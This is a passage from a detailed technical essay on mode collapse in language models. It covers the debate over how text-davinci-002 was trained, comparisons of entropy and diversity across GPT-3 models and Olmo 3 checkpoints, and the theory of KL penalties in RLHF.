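There is also some evidence that OpenAI had answers from RLHF models to draw on. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of the answers their labelers compared came from supervised models and some from PPO models. According to the January footnote, the deployed models used the same human feedback data. But OpenAI never said that the answers rated 7 out of 7 came from this set of comparisons, so the indirect route is possible but not established.

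If RLHF models wrote only a minority of the answers, their influence would depend on the ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they wrote 30% of the candidates and got a perfect score 40% of the time, while the other models got one 10% of the time. RLHF models would then account for 63% of the model-written examples. Even that might not explain the extreme probabilities that janus found. If the RLHF models always used a certain token and the other models used it half the time, the new model would learn a probability of about 82%. For that probability to reach 99%, RLHF models would have to write 98% of the examples. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model doesn't exactly reproduce its training mix on questions it has never seen. But the simplest way to get near-certain answers is for nearly all the examples to agree, whichever models wrote them.

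The ratings could also have narrowed the output with no RLHF model involved. Keeping only the top-rated answers changes their probabilities as follows:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · s(y)

Here s(y) is the chance that a labeler gives answer y a perfect score. This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with s(y) in place of e^(r/β). Suppose a model gives hedged and direct answers equally often, and labelers give perfect scores to 40% of the hedged answers and 20% of the direct ones. After one round of selection and imitation, 67% of the answers will be hedged. If each new model learns only from the previous model's selected answers, the share reaches 97% after five rounds. So a chain of FeedME models could develop a strong preference for one kind of answer without PPO or a reward model.

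Telling these possibilities apart would require giving janus's prompts to the models that wrote the examples and finding out how many examples each model contributed. OpenAI could presumably have done this. Outsiders never had the list of models, and they can no longer repeat janus's tests on text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* gave developers until 4 January 2024 to move off the older completion models, including text-davinci-002.

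Even if the hypothesis is true, the original post is still wrong, because Janus claimed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 itself with RLHF and offered no evidence about the models that generated its training examples. But the hypothesis does rule out the opposite overstatement, that text-davinci-002 proves mode collapse can arise with no RLHF anywhere in a model's history.

### Did OpenAI lie?

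In February 2025, LessWrong users argued about who was to blame for the confusion. One user had thought that OpenAI was deceitful about matters such as its conversion to a for-profit company but generally wouldn't lie about its research, and now considered the InstructGPT episode a "pretty definitive case of lying".

Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper. The user said that people who didn't read the documentation very carefully could easily believe it was, and that OpenAI as an organization had done little to correct them, although individual researchers had. The accuser answered that the mistake was more than easy to make, and challenged the other user to name a single person who had avoided it between the January announcement and the index. The accuser held that OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading,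 for ten months of 2022, but was less sure about the period after the index.

The accuser has a good case that the announcement misled people. Analytics India Magazine reported that OpenAI had used RLHF to make InstructGPT and that InstructGPT was now the API's default, so a reader would naturally conclude that the default models were trained with RLHF. *OpenAI’s InstructGPT* (2022), published by Scale, one of the companies that supplied OpenAI's labelers, referred readers to OpenAI's announcement or the paper for details of how the default models were developed. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which criticizes janus's conclusion, also describes OpenAI as "very unclear" about how it had trained text-davinci-002.

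But a widespread misreading isn't evidence that OpenAI intended to deceive readers, and the footnote is evidence that it didn't. A company trying to pass off FeedME models as RLHF models would have had no reason to state, in the same document, that the deployed models used a different method. Janus's sources partly answer the challenge to name someone who knew better, since they knew by 19 November, before the probable date of the index, although they may have been insiders. The index doesn't contradict the paper's account of its own experiments, but OpenAI blurred the connection between those experiments and the product.

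The weakest point in OpenAI's defense is the word "slightly". FeedME left out the reward model and PPO, which were central to what the announcement called the core technique, and that is a major difference to anyone studying what RLHF does to a model. A customer who only wanted a model that followed instructions might agree that the difference was slight, since FeedME used similar data and the same kind of labelers. The announcement can fairly be called misleading, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI lied. None of this excuses janus for naming a cause in a title without a source.

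OpenAI also gave few details about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the replacement for these models. The Decoder reports that the company said only that it had trained the new model "similarly" to earlier Instruct models, and referred readers to the January 2022 announcement.

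## Comparing the released GPT-3 models

The release of text-davinci-003 in late November 2022 let outsiders compare an RLHF model with text-davinci-002. In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported the results of testing both models on some of janus's prompts. The post came out of Conjecture, where janus also worked, but its conclusion was close to the reverse of janus's. The FeedME model, text-davinci-002, collapsed more than the RLHF model. The author accepted that RLHF can lower a model's entropy, but knew of no strong argument that it does so more than ordinary fine-tuning.

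### Five prompts for a random number

The numerical tests used five prompts, each ending where the model had to supply an integer. Two came from janus's post: a bare question and answer, and a chat with a friendly AI assistant. Another asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100. The last two imitated a Python session and a Unix shell session in which a command had just called for a random integer. The author compared how the base model code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 distributed probability over the possible numbers.

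On janus's question-and-answer prompt, text-davinci-002 favored 97, but text-davinci-003 didn't. This is a minor counterexample to the idea that RLHF itself makes a model favor 97. Janus had already found that rewording the prompt often changed text-davinci-002's most likely answer to 33 or 42, so the spread of the whole distribution matters more than whether it peaks at one particular number.

The author therefore also compared entropies on janus's two prompts and the two computer sessions, and found that the base model's was not consistently the highest. The author acknowledged, however, that text-davinci-002 did seem to collapse on janus's two prompts. A collapse was unlikely in the computer sessions, since janus had seen text-davinci-002 spread its numbers evenly in a Python session. The author noted that the sessions' format was unlike the text used for tuning and invited readers to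 find a collapse in such sessions. Early attempts to make the two session prompts more like questions and answers didn't produce one, which is slight evidence against the idea that format alone determines whether the model collapses.

On the "uniformly at random" prompt, the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The author later added that this result was weaker than hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to be answering with a number from 0 to 100. The measurement was also incomplete, since OpenAI's API didn't give the probability of every token. If 10% of the probability lies outside the integers, it adds 0.3 bits to the entropy when it is all on one token and 1.9 bits when it is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000. That difference is large compared with the maximum of 6.66 bits for 101 integers.

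### A change of base model

The first version of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* used davinci as the base model, as janus had. A commenter objected that OpenAI had built both tuned models from code-davinci-002, so the author added that model and made it the main comparison.

The author said the change made little difference to the observations, with one exception. Davinci had by far the lowest entropy in one case, but code-davinci-002 never did. The davinci result had been the most surprising in the post because it suggested that a model with no tuning could be much narrower than one with RLHF. The remaining claim is that an RLHF model sometimes has higher entropy than its base model. This refutes the idea that RLHF always narrows the next-token distribution, but not that it usually does.

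### The lawyer leaves again

The author also went back to janus's greentext about the lawyer for LaMDA, this time with davinci alone. The prompt was the story up to a line in which anon reminds the other character that machines are not people and do not have rights. The author didn't think anything in the prompt mentioned leaving. Of ten completions at temperature 0.3, six had somebody leave, three fell into a loop of repeated lines, and one did neither.

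If an untuned model also ends the argument by having anon walk out, the prompt probably makes that ending likely. That would weaken janus's case that the repeated exit is a sign of collapse.

The test is still rough. Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the low temperature makes davinci's most likely continuations even more likely. A continuation twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes ten times as likely at 0.3. Sampling at low temperature is also known to produce loops. A fairer test would sample code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 a hundred times each at temperature 1, from the same line, and count the exits.

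The author then cited text-davinci-003 as evidence against the hypothesis that text-davinci-002 had picked up its habits by imitating RLHF models. The author argued that if RLHF models give varied answers, imitating them can't have caused another model to collapse. But text-davinci-003 came later, so it can't have written any examples that text-davinci-002 imitated. OpenAI might have trained earlier RLHF models with a different reward model or a weaker KL penalty, which could have made their answers less varied. The post itself attributed text-davinci-003's variety to the penalty keeping it close to its base model.

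### Gwern's reply

Gwern Branwen, who had spent a lot of time getting these models to write poetry, called the post an interesting attempt but wasn't convinced that janus was wrong about the phenomenon. He wrote that reinforcement learning has a long history of collapsing onto a few outputs and of needing hacks to prevent it. He also cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the RLHF version of the model was much less well calibrated. The author had already added that finding to the post as an example of RLHF models having lower entropy.

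Gwern's main evidence was that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 wouldn't write kinds of poetry that text-davinci-002 and davinci produced easily. He wrote that everyone who generated more than a few poems with the newer models seemed to notice this. When asked for unrhymed verse, they kept producing rhymed verse described as unrhymed. He had recently spent a few hours trying to generate waka, a form of Japanese verse, with text-davinci-003 and hadn't got one usable poem. The poems didn't rhyme, but they were all "hopelessly Hallmarkesque". Text-davinci-002 easily varied the topic or even switched to another form.

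He suspected a problem with the measurement and thought Janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". On this view, RLHF could be making models less varied even if Janus's examples, including the peak at 97 and the lawyer's exit, were coincidental or didn't replicate.

The author replied that the post wasn't meant to refute the mode-collapse results. The tests came before a search for clearer examples, which the author hoped to use as the basis for a project examining the model's internals. The author also asked whether Gwern believed both tuned models collapse, but on different prompts.

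Gwern thought the difference was one of degree. He ranked davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003, and said he hadn't used code-davinci-002 enough to place it. Text-davinci-002 wrote mediocre verse by default, but a better prompt or a few examples changed that so easily that he barely noticed. Text-davinci-003 was much harder to redirect. He first thought GPT-4 was as easy to redirect as text-davinci-002, but later withdrew this, unsure whether OpenAI's updates had made its poetry worse or he had been too impressed at the start.

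What a model writes by default is different from how far a prompt can change it. The random-number tests measure only the default, while Gwern's complaint about text-davinci-003 was mostly that prompts did little to change its output. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its subtitle, which lists "default collapse" and "the loss of in-context steerability" separately.

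Gwern's evidence is also informal. He gave no prompts or counts in his reply, and he knew which model had written each poem. It would have been easy to run a blind test by mixing waka from both models, having someone sort them by subject and mood without knowing their source, and comparing how many groups each model's poems fell into.

Gwern's memory of the order of events is also doubtful. He recalled being surprised by janus's claim that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, because text-davinci-003 seemed so much more collapsed. The author pointed out that janus had published both the claim and the correction before text-davinci-003 existed. Gwern may simply have read janus's post late, but later knowledge of the models' training can easily shape a ranking put together from memory over several months.

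### Many wordings, one ending

Gwern's point about measurement is stronger than his evidence. He compared the models to a chess player who is far better than the opponent and may have many winning moves at every turn. A model could likewise have many choices for each next word and still end every story the same way. He thought the OpenAI model whose stories all ended at a wedding party might look normal, or even unusually varied, on a graph of next-token entropy.

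The arithmetic bears him out. Call the whole story S and its ending K. Since the story determines the ending, the entropy of the story splits into two parts:

H(S) = H(K) + H(S | K)

H(K) measures the variety of endings, and H(S | K) measures the variety of stories that share an ending. If stories are 300 tokens long and average 2 bits of entropy per token, their total entropy is 600 bits. With 1,000 equally likely endings, H(K) is about 10 of those bits. If every story instead ends at a wedding and nothing else changes, H(K) drops to zero, but the average falls only from 2 bits per token to 1.97. Slightly more varied wording would bring the average back to 2 and hide the loss of variety in endings.

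Gwern suggested measuring entropy over longer sequences, but that alone wouldn't help, because 10 bits are as hard to see in a total of 600 as in an average. He also suggested comparing the texts by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, ideally so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so stories that all end at weddings should form a tight cluster. The author had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it put plainly similar completions far apart.

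When a model is asked for a random number, the whole answer is a single token, so the token's entropy exactly measures the variety of the answers. The March post therefore measured the right quantity for its numerical prompts, but the results can't be extended to stories or poems. Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists because each output looks good alone, and the loss of variety appears only across a large collection.

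### 4,374 stories

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) examined a large collection of outputs from three OpenAI models: davinci-instruct-beta, tuned only by SFT; text-davinci-003; and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Social scientists had begun using language models to stand in for people of different backgrounds, and Hamilton wanted to know whether tuned models could still write as different people.

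Each prompt asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory from a particular kind of author. Hamilton varied the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, and whether the audience was one person or a group. These five variables and the type of story had three settings each. With two phrasings of the request and three models, that made 3⁶ × 2 × 3 = 4,374 combinations. Hamilton generated one story for each, or 1,458 per model, at a temperature of 1 and with a limit of 400 tokens, about 300 words.

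A program called BERTopic then grouped the stories by vocabulary. It detected more topics in the stories from gpt-3.5-turbo than in those from the other models. The extra topics suggest repetition rather than variety, because a topic forms only when several stories share distinctive words, and gpt-3.5-turbo's topics were as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man". For each of the older models, the program found no coherent topic in most of the stories, and the topics it did find consisted of common words such as "said" and "just". Hamilton also read stories and found that gpt-3.5-turbo repeatedly used characters called Amara, Rachel and Mary, whatever kind of author the prompt specified.

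Hamilton concluded that successive versions of GPT-3 suffer from increasing mode collapse and suspected "overalignment" as the cause. The results support the narrower claim that gpt-3.5-turbo differs from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003. They don't clearly separate the older two from each other, although only text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF. If RLHF by itself made stories repetitive, text-davinci-003's stories should have been clearly more repetitive than davinci-instruct-beta's.

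The number of topics is also an awkward measure because it depends on coherence as well as repetition. The program finds little to group in a rambling story, so a model that learns to stick to its subject will produce more detectable topics even if its subjects are no less varied. The study has no significance test, and without a base model it can't show how much variety there was originally. Because it uses only one story per prompt, it can show that a model ignores the requested author, but not how much the model's answers to the same prompt differ.

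Hamilton believed that no published work had reported mode collapse in language models. But the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already listed it as a known problem, citing papers from as early as 2021. The survey attributes it partly to reinforcement learning and suggests the switch away from the pretraining objective as a plausible reason. Hamilton's study is still cited, for example in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), but it is now a historical result because OpenAI has retired the older models.

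### What else differed between the models

All of these comparisons used models that OpenAI had built as products. Between any two of them, more changed than whether OpenAI had used RLHF:

| Model | Starting point | Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Original GPT-3 pretraining | None |
| code-davinci-002 | Further pretraining | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Probably an early GPT-3 model | SFT |
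| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002, perhaps by way of another tuned model | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Unclear | RLHF and further tuning for conversation |

Why text-davinci-003 does not favor 97 depends on the order of training. OpenAI could have made it by applying PPO to text-davinci-002, in which case reinforcement learning removed an existing collapse. Or OpenAI could have started from a separate SFT model that never favored 97, in which case PPO may have had no effect on this prompt. The graph would look the same in either case.

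The training data could explain Gwern's poems just as well as the training method. If the people rating answers preferred cheerful rhyming verse, FeedME and RLHF would both push a model toward it, and the model with more ratings of poems would end up narrower. One commenter suggested that ChatGPT's behavior might also come from its longer prompts or the hidden instructions OpenAI puts before each conversation.

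The term "RLHF" itself covers several ingredients. When debating whether RLHF needs hacks to prevent collapse, the March post's author cited a paper from Anthropic, another AI company, as mentioning that the KL penalty might not matter at all, which is hard to reconcile with the post's own explanation. Gwern replied that OpenAI had also mixed training on the original pretraining text into its RLHF, which has much the same effect as a penalty. The author agreed that this choice probably affected the finished model more than the SFT model from which PPO began did. If text-davinci-003 kept its variety because of the added text, we can infer little from its results about an RLHF model trained without that text.

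One participant in the discussion thought OpenAI's decision to keep such details obscure was plausibly good for the world, but found it frustrating that people had spent so much energy guessing at them. Another thought OpenAI should have been open from the start. A commenter reported that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002, and that the GPT-4 base model apparently wouldn't be available through the API either. To find the step responsible for mode collapse, researchers would have to measure variety after each stage of a known training process, as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* set out to do.

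## Training experiments on where output diversity is lost

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked a series of models through a typical tuning process under controlled conditions. It distinguished the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This supports Gwern's warning that next-token entropy can fail to reflect a loss of variety in whole stories.

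An earlier study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing SFT models with RLHF models. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better, but their outputs were less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and among answers to different prompts. Janus's general suspicion about RLHF therefore had some basis, even though it was wrong about text-davinci-002. The comparison does not capture any diversity that SFT had already removed from the base model.

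Later studies attributed the loss of diversity to different training steps. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite work that attributed it to SFT in reasoning tasks, the reward step in creative tasks, and direct preference optimization in storytelling. They suspected that the training data might explain the disagreement.

### Three routes from one base model

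Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every stage. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. All descend from the same base model by one of three routes:

| Lineage | SFT | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million reasoning examples by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000 pairs of answers | 105,000 prompts |
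| Instruct | Starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, then 2.2 million examples from several sources, including three GPT models | 260,000 pairs of answers | Same stage as Think |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Applied directly to the base model, in six variants |

Think models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Instruct models answer directly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one labeled as better than the other. It skips the separate reward model and PPO, but it starts from the same theory as RLHF. At the RLHF optimum, π is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

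r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + C

where C is the same for every answer to a given prompt. C cancels when this goes into the earlier formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m_A − m_B)), with m_y = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The training penalty is −log P for each pair that A won. Training lowers it by raising A's probability relative to the reference model, or by lowering B's. The pull toward the reference model is weaker than the formula suggests, because if A wins every time the pair comes up, the penalty keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

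The reinforcement learning stage in Olmo 3 also differs from RLHF. It has no KL penalty, and its rewards are verifiable, meaning that a program can check, for example, whether a math answer is correct. The study therefore tests SFT, preference training by DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but not PPO against a model of human preferences.

### How different are sixteen answers?

Karouzos and colleagues chose 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They usually used 500 prompts per task and drew 16 answers to each at temperature 0.6. They removed the Think models' reasoning before comparing the answers, so all the results concern only the final answers.

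They embed the answers with a model called SBERT, and their main measure is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all 120 pairs of answers. Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. If 15 of the 16 answers are identical and one is unrelated, the SBERT score is 0.125 and the Vendi score is about 1.3. If the answers split into two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the SBERT score is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2.

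The other two measures help show what kind of variety changed. One, called EAD, counts distinct words and short word sequences, adjusted for length. The other uses a program that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another, so it can detect answers that use similar language to make opposing claims. Using several measures matters because embeddings can mislead, as became clear in the March 2023 comparison of OpenAI's models.

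### SFT removed variety, then restored some

Averaged over the 15 tasks, the models kept the following shares of the base model's SBERT diversity:

| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT, and the later stages barely changed the total. Instruct's SFT began from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of that diversity left. Instruct's own SFT raised diversity by 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as collapsing at DPO, which is right if we count from the point where the lineages separate. But Instruct's SFT checkpoint was already 38 points below the base model, a bigger gap than the 23 points DPO added.

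These comparisons are much better evidence than the ones users could make with GPT-3, because each checkpoint differs from the previous one by a single known stage. They also make it hard to say in general whether SFT narrows a model, since the same method removed most of the variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT has no built-in bias toward collapse. Some models start with more variety than the target data and others with less, and fine-tuning can bring either kind closer to the data.

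The loss in Think shows that imitation can remove most of a model's variety without a reward model. That makes FeedME a credible but unproven cause of the collapse in text-davinci-002. Reinforcement learning could still have contributed indirectly to the loss in Think, because DeepSeek-R1, one of Think's two teachers, had gone through it, and Think may have copied a narrowness that began there. The same doubt applies to FeedME, which drew on mixed sources. Gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* claims more generally that models without RLHF pick up mode collapse by imitating ChatGPT's output. The Instruct lineage is a partial counterexample, since its diversity rose even though its data included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

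The effect of reinforcement learning varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Think gained diversity mainly in programming and summarization. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during reinforcement learning, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because these models hadn't improved much, and a model can keep its variety simply by changing little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Another language model, used as a judge, chose their stories over the base model's about half the time, as expected if nothing had changed. Comparing the lineages at equal accuracy would be a fairer test.

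### Better stories with less variety

Most of the lost diversity was in meaning rather than vocabulary. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct words and word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its SBERT diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Gwern had predicted this combination of varied wording and similar stories. The judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

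Losing some of the variety was also an improvement, because a model that gives ten different wrong answers to a math problem is more diverse than one that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct answers only, on six tasks where they could check correctness. On IFEval, which tests instructions about format, 83% of the narrowing remained. The figure was 57% to 64% on the math tasks, 38% on one programming test, and less than 10% on another. So a total score that shows "mode collapse" can reflect mostly fewer mistakes or mostly fewer good alternatives, depending on the task.

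Because of this narrowing, users gain less accuracy from sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but its answers were also so alike that the extra 15 added almost no information.

### What data composition can explain

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns to data composition. They argue that Think's SFT data came from two closely related teachers whose answers covered a small range, so a model that fit them well had to become narrow, leaving DPO little diversity to remove. Instruct's broader data left more diversity for DPO to remove.

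This is plausible, but the study didn't vary data composition alone. Instruct started from a different point than Think and went through two rounds of SFT. The datasets also differed in the number of sources, the subjects, the presence of reasoning and the use of software tools, and the two lineages used different DPO pairs. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that retraining an already collapsed model might account for part of Instruct's recovery. In their abstract, they write that the location of the loss "co-varies" with the data, which their results support, but also that data composition determines the collapse, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They leave direct tests of data composition to future work.

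A direct test would start from the same base model each time and keep the prompts, number of examples and format fixed. Only the number of teachers supplying the answers would change, from one to two to ten. If diversity rose with the number of teachers, the explanation would be much better supported.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that writing a chain of thought steers every answer to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the Think models answered immediately. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but diversity didn't recover at any stage, although stories became slightly more varied, with a gain of 0.046 on the SBERT scale. The narrowness therefore seems to come from what the model learned rather than from the format of its output. The test is a little artificial, though, because the models had never learned to answer with an empty reasoning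 section.

The two lineages also finished close together, at 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not the final floor. Two lineages that share an SFT checkpoint are weak evidence that any floor exists.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) varies the training itself. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had one answer for each side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained some copies of a model to favor one side and others to favor the opposite side, on six such differences. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held out all the questions about work and family for testing.

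After a small part of the first pass through the SFT data, the models chose the favored side on nearly all the test questions. They also favored it on questions about work and family, and when answering in their own words. This is unsurprising, since every training example favored that side. But models that had been good at following prompts that described the other side and told them to answer accordingly also gradually stopped doing so during training. All three methods produced both effects.

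An outsider who saw either effect therefore couldn't infer the training method from it, as janus had tried to do with text-davinci-002. However, the experiment doesn't rank the methods. Dierking and colleagues say that their measures of training pressure have no common scale across methods, and they used DPO and RLHF on different models. GPT-4.1 mini had also been tuned before the experiment, so not every starting point was a base model in the usual sense.

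They then tested whether the models could still tell which answer matched the requested side. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability but mostly left the default preference in place. This might help explain Gwern's complaint that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 wrote rhymed verse and called it unrhymed. Nobody has run the recognition test on those models, so the connection is a guess.

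With DPO and RLHF, models trained with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model lost more steerability after the same number of steps. The penalty therefore offered some protection in this experiment, but how much it can offer in general depends on the objective's optimum.

### What a KL penalty protects

Without a KL penalty, the best policy is always to give the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a language model that can write only the single best text.

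A penalty changes the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The March 2023 post used an informal version of this argument to explain why text-davinci-003's answers had stayed varied.

The optimum is easy to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

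J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β), and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum.

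Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C. The reference model prefers A, and β = 0.2:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 89.0 | 0.749 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 29.7 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.57 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Nearly all of this drop comes from removing the wrong answer, and A is still three times as likely as B. Weakening the penalty further lowers entropy only slightly, to 0.56 nats as β approaches zero.

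The example depends on A and B having exactly equal rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the published version of the theory paper discussed with janus's observations, work out what happens otherwise. For any two answers, Z cancels from the ratio of their optimal probabilities:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

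There are three cases:

- If the reference probabilities are equal, the ratio is e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. With Δr = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the better answer is about 10⁴³ times as likely.
- If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β.
- If both differ, the two answers are equally likely only when r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β[log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

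In the example, giving B a reward of 1.1 would make it as likely as A at β = 0.091. B would be more likely than A only if the penalty were weaker than this, and at β = 0.01 it would be more than 7,000 times as likely.

The proof that every answer keeps some probability is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that users will see every answer. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard and call an optimum diverse only if all the high-reward answers have high probability.

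The claim in their title also holds only under certain conditions. A weak penalty combined with unequal rewards can produce severe collapse. With equal rewards, the correct answers keep their old proportions, so there is no mode collapse if the term means a loss of variety compared with the starting model. The objective fails to fix an existing imbalance but doesn't create one. A strong penalty, or equal rewards with a balanced reference model, gives an optimum that isn't collapsed.

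The penalty also keeps the model close to the reference model, whether or not the reference model's outputs are varied. OpenAI used the SFT model as the reference for InstructGPT, so if SFT had already made one answer dominant, the penalty would have helped keep it dominant. This may be why Think's diversity rose slightly during reinforcement learning without a penalty, since a penalty would have kept it close to an already narrow model. Karouzos and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they didn't train a version with the penalty for comparison.

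### When training misses the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their theory by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. They ran the experiment with several penalty strengths and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

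They present this as support for the theory, but the collapse is worse than the theory predicts. When both answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a perfectly trained model should still say 2 sometimes unless the starting model almost never did. Any run that settled on 2 is even harder to explain, because the optimum can't reverse the starting model's preference between equally rewarded answers. The training process must have added to the collapse, possibly through chance. A number that happens to come up more often early in training earns more rewards, which makes it come up even more often.

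Other theorists look for the cause in the gap between the optimum and what training achieves. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) blame the direction of the KL divergence that reinforcement learning minimizes. Minimizing it in that direction penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs the target excludes, but only lightly for leaving out some of the outputs the target includes. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this should matter only when the model is too inflexible to match the target, since a flexible model that reaches the optimum matches the target exactly.

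*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how inflexibility could interact with a weak penalty. In a hypothetical case, training can reach only two policies. One gives varied answers, 98% of them correct, at a divergence of 0.7 nats from the reference model. The other repeats a single correct answer, at a divergence of 5 nats. With β = 0.1, the varied policy scores higher, 0.91 to 0.50. With β = 0.001, the repetitive policy scores higher, 0.995 to 0.979, because a small gain in correctness now outweighs a large loss of variety. The paper calls its conclusion a qualitative prediction. This mechanism can't easily explain the test with 1s and 2s, since a language model should have no trouble representing a coin flip.

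*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, under idealized learning, maximizing average reward is enough to cause collapse, so insufficient exploration and a weak penalty are incomplete explanations.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried changing the target. Their method, MARA, gives a bonus to good answers that the reference model considers unlikely. In the earlier example, B would get an extra 0.22, just enough to make it as likely as A. With the same training algorithm, the model learned to produce 1s and 2s about equally often in many runs with this bonus. So the choice of reward affects collapse, even if it isn't the only cause.

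The results were less clear in a creative task where a reward model stood in for human preferences, a setup much closer to RLHF. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the diversity of meaning from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences rose. MARA improved most of the other scores, but its diversity of meaning was still 0.186 or 0.193, depending on the version. These losses were much smaller than the 62% that Think lost at SFT, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

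### Raters who prefer familiar text

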